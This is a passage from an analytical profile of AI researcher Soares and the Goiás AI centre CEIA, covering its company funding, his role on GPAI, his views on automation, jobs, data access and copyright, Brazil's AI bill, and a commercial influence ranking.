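The centre appears to be counting the customers of the companies it works with. Soares's examples were digital platforms, insurance and delivery services, and Embrapii lists the food delivery company iFood among INF's partners. A few large clients could produce a very large total. Recovery alone has more than 35 million people on its books, and Telma Soares coordinated a project to help it decide what discounts to offer debtors. CEIA's work may affect those people, but few would say they use it.

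Adding up customer lists would also count some people more than once. Two apps with 60 million and 50 million users reach 110 million people only if nobody uses both. CEIA may have corrected for this, but the press reports don't explain how the figure was calculated, and no outside body appears to have checked it. Soares's statement is best read as an estimate of how many people deal with companies that have used CEIA's work. It does not show how much that work matters to the services they receive.

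### Dependence on company money

The Goiás press has mostly covered CEIA through announcements and interviews with its leaders, and that coverage includes no critics of its company funding. An obvious risk of the model is that companies choose most of the problems. Embrapii also tracks how much of the project money comes from companies and how many of a unit's proposals become contracts, which gives a centre good reason to prefer work that a client will pay for soon.

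Fapeg's priorities in 2019 were similar. While it was setting up CEIA, its programme for researchers in all fields reached only 11% of its target. The budget freeze may explain much of that shortfall, so the new centre shouldn't be blamed for it, but applied AI did better than most subjects that year.

CEIA's leaders accept that companies will not pay for everything. Soares said in 2021 that long-term government investment had sustained AI through decades of theoretical work. At the announcement of the R$78 million plan, Telma Soares told Paulo that basic research has historically depended on public funding, at CEIA and around the world. The new money gives the centre some freedom to choose its own problems. However, it averages R$13 million a year, about a ninth of the value of the contracts CEIA signed in 2026.

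## What public roles has he held, and what does he say about AI?

In 2021 Brazil's science ministry nominated Soares to the data governance group of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), an intergovernmental body linked to the OECD. He was one of six Brazilian researchers nominated for a two-year term, O Popular reported.

Fifteen members, including the United States, India and the European Union, launched GPAI in June 2020, and Brazil joined that December. Experts from universities, companies and civil society worked in four groups, on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. They wrote reports and ran small projects. They could recommend policies, but no government had to adopt them.

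The data governance group studied how organisations collect, share and use the data that AI systems learn from. One of its early subjects was the data trust, in which an independent steward manages data on behalf of the people it describes. Soares told O Popular that the group had to weigh the benefits and risks of differences between countries' rules, and identify the legal instruments and organisations best able to harmonise them. The group had held three rounds of discussion by then.

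O Popular's wording suggests that all six Brazilians joined the data group. That would be a lot of seats for one country, so the ministry may have spread them across GPAI's four groups. The article dates from the start of Soares's term and mentions no report or proposal by him, so it is evidence that he was nominated but not of what he contributed.

A two-year term would have ended in 2023. In July 2024, GPAI and the OECD merged their AI work into one partnership, which kept the GPAI name and had 44 members.

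Soares believed the invitation came because of the work at UFG. He said that 70% of the R$40 million CEIA had attracted came from companies outside Goiás, and that many of them had since set up in the state to be near the centre.

### Jobs and productivity

In the same 2021 interview, Soares said that the world was going through a new industrial revolution that would end some jobs and create others, and that Brazil needed policies to deal with this. He gave the example of electronic turnstiles replacing bus fare collectors, and asked whether anyone had taken care to retrain the people who lost their jobs. He wanted the country to show that it was "organised to minimise the effects of this revolution".

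An electronic turnstile can work without AI, and Soares gave no figures on what happened to the collectors. The example still illustrates a real problem, because the bus company saves the wage that the collector loses and has little reason of its own to pay for retraining. Soares did not say who should pay.

He was more optimistic in October 2021, when CEIA inaugurated its Nvidia computer. He told O Popular that AI would relieve the state's attorneys of routine document work and free them to develop a legal argument or decide how to answer a petition. He said people should do what they are good at, not what is "repetitive and boring". This hope is reasonable for attorneys, because routine reading is only part of their job, but less so for fare collectors, whose job is almost entirely the repetitive task.

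By June 2026 he was emphasising productivity. Strickland reported that he told the Brasília Summit AI offered a "window of opportunity", because all the great technological revolutions had brought productivity gains. He is broadly right about the history, although the gains can be slow. American factories began installing electric motors in the late nineteenth century, but their big productivity gains came in the 1920s.

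Higher productivity can cut jobs or add them. Suppose 100 couriers deliver 1,000 parcels a day, and better route planning lets each deliver 12.5 instead of 10. The company then needs only 80 couriers for the same parcels. If it cuts its prices and orders rise to 1,250 a day, it needs all 100, and if orders rise further it would have to hire more. The outcome depends on how strongly customers respond to lower prices, which Strickland does not discuss in the account of the speech.

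Even if the number of jobs does not fall, different people may get them. Soares told the summit that new professions come from specialisation, mainly in research and in master's and doctoral programmes. Few former fare collectors could take that route. The productivity argument does not resolve his 2021 worry that skilled jobs were going unfilled while unemployment was high, and faster automation could make that mismatch worse.

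The two positions are compatible if somebody retrains the people who lose their jobs, as he urged in 2021. Strickland's article does not mention retraining, but it is a short report of a talk on how AI can help the private sector, so the omission is weak evidence that he has changed his mind.

### Access to data

Soares argued in 2021 that AI needs large amounts of data and that legal rules can put it out of reach. One of his concerns was the cost of public data, which O Popular linked to Law 14.129, Brazil's digital government law of March 2021. The article reported that President Jair Bolsonaro had vetoed paragraph 3 of Article 29, which set charges for using certain public data. It then gave Soares's view that "the mechanism" makes products built on public data unviable.

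He presumably meant the charge, since vetoing it makes data cheaper. The opening of Article 29, which did become law, also favours access by letting society freely use the data that public service providers publish, subject to data protection principles. But O Popular also reported that he expected GPAI's group to recommend changes to the law, which is hard to explain if the veto had already removed the obstacle. Either the newspaper muddled the effect of the veto or Soares had other changes in mind.

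His point about cost holds in any case, because AI developers use so much data. If each record cost one centavo (R$0.01), for example, someone checking ten records would pay ten centavos, but a team that needed 327 million, the number in his diabetes study, would pay R$3.27 million.

His other concern was copyright. He said the data in a product are not the "property" of copyright holders, but the holders can still obstruct access to them. Copyright generally protects a work's expression, not the facts in it, so his claim is well supported for something like a table of rainfall figures. Articles, photographs and recordings are harder cases, because a developer who trains a model on them also copies the expression. The question matters for his own work on speech recognition.

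### Regulation and risk

The copyright dispute returned with the AI bill, PL 2338/2023. At the November 2025 seminar in Goiânia, Rodolfo Fücher, vice-president of the software industry association ABES, said the bill's copyright article would make AI development in Brazil unviable because developers cannot list and license every item they train on. Soares's 2021 remark suggests a similar view, but he made it two years before the bill existed, and he is not among the speakers in the summary by Carneiro and Fernandes.

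The speaker from CEIA was his colleague Eliomar Araújo de Lima, who thought the bill "protects well, but innovates little". Araújo de Lima objected to its broad definition of AI and its single standard for businesses of every size. He also said that deep learning systems may be unable to give the explanations the bill requires, and preferred rules that make systems traceable. He wanted a shorter law built around guidelines, and warned that too much bureaucracy could drive talent abroad. The summary does not attribute these views to Soares or to CEIA as a whole.

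Soares's other remarks don't make clear whether he supports or opposes the bill. He shares the wish to keep talent in the country. But Fücher also complained that courts might require companies to reduce the harm AI does to workers, and Soares had called in 2021 for policies to help those workers, though he may have meant public training schemes, which would put no duty on employers.

The AI risk Soares has spoken about is unemployment. In his 2021 interviews with O Popular and in the 2026 articles by Strickland and Campos, he does not discuss dangers such as criminal misuse or AI systems that escape human control, and he takes no position on PL 2338/2023 or on the AI law that Goiás has passed. O Popular reports that he agreed with the OECD's May 2019 ethical guidelines for AI, but the example he gave was again the fare collectors.

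### Public science, company problems and local talent

Soares argued for long-term public research funding in October 2021, just after the federal government cut R$655 million from science. He compared valuing science to planting seeds for later projects. The history of his own speciality supports his argument, since public grants in Canada helped fund research on neural networks when most companies saw little use for them.

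He has since spoken more about business. In May 2025 the business news site NeoFeed interviewed him on its AI podcast about UFG's projects with start-ups and large companies. At the Brasília Summit a year later, he said that private companies "hold the problems" and should take them to a research institute.

These two arguments are compatible if public money pays for methods that no company wants yet and companies later find uses for them. They conflict when publicly funded research and company projects need the same professors. A company can bring only the problems it already knows about and can afford to work on, so companies might never pay for research on a disease that mainly affects poor people, or on speech recognition for a language with a few thousand speakers.

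In 2021 Soares described the benefits of working with industry as a cascade in which the university gains money and prestige, companies become more competitive, and society gets economic development. The last step is the least certain, because Goiás benefits much less if the companies and graduates go elsewhere.

In a joint interview with Campos in July 2026, he and Telma Woerle de Lima Soares said they wanted talented people not to have to leave Goiás "to reach the top of their careers". They hoped the state's new Innovation and AI District would help by offering shared infrastructure, mentoring for start-ups, and internships, as it is meant to do. Good local jobs would probably matter more than any of these, since a programmer in Goiânia can now work for a foreign company without moving.

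The pair also told Campos that it was "perfectly achievable" for Goiás to become one of the world's leaders in AI over the next ten years. They did not give a measure for this. The state would be competing with places that have far more money, whether the measure was research papers, start-ups or computing power.

### The state honour and the influence ranking

The two gave the interview to mark the Ordem do Mérito Anhanguera, a state honour they received on 21 July 2026. They said it belonged to every researcher, student, company and public official who had believed in the work, and praised the state government for treating innovation as serious public policy. The honour shows how highly the government values CEIA, but it is not an independent assessment, because the state helped create the centre and still funds it.

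In August, O Popular reported that Soares had come first in the AI category of Pulso 2026/2027, a study of influential people in different areas of the Brazilian economy. Those ranked below him included Alexandre Chiavegatto, a professor at the University of São Paulo, and Anderson Rocha, a specialist in AI and computer forensics. Soares said he was surprised to come first but less surprised to be on the list, because he knew he had a national reputation in the field.

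Deck and Nexus, two companies in the communications group FSB Holding, carried out the study. Nexus describes itself as the group's research and data company in *Reputação das marcas* (2024), a survey of what Brazilians think of brands. Deck and Nexus also produced a list of 30 influential people in communication and marketing, which is probably part of the same study. In *30 profissionais mais influentes na comunicação e marketing*, Schnaider (2026) reported the companies' conclusion that brands now look for reputation and technical authority in the people they work with.

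The study therefore seems to have been designed with marketing in mind. In the same week, NeoFeed reported a Nexus survey in which 65% of executives saw a direct effect of influence on their company's finances, but only 17% had a formal strategy for it. A communications group can sell its services to companies that see this effect but have no strategy, so it has a commercial reason to publish rankings of influential people. The ranking may still be right, but this motive is a reason to want to know the method.

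O Popular does not explain how Deck and Nexus chose or ranked the names, and the method could change the result. For example, a count of social media followers would favour people who post often, and a survey of executives would favour someone whose centre works with dozens of companies. First place suggests that Soares is prominent in Brazilian AI, but without the method it cannot show that he has had more effect on the field than Chiavegatto or Rocha. The education site Brasil Escola stated the result as fact in its headline, *Professor da UFG é o mais influente em Inteligência Artificial do Brasil*.

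On 27 August the American magazine Time published an unranked list of the 100 most influential people in AI. Gomez (2026), in *Brasileira entra na lista da Time dos 100 mais influentes em IA*, reported that the only Brazilian on it was Veronyka Gimenes, co-founder of the organisation Código Não Binário, who teaches people to use technology to defend themselves online. Giannini (2026), in *Quem são os brasileiros na lista da Time dos cem mais influentes*, wrote of several Brazilians, perhaps because he counted people who have made their careers abroad. If Gomez is right, Time left out the person whom Deck and Nexus had placed first in Brazil that month. This does not refute their list, because Time's covered the whole world and included activists as well as researchers and executives.
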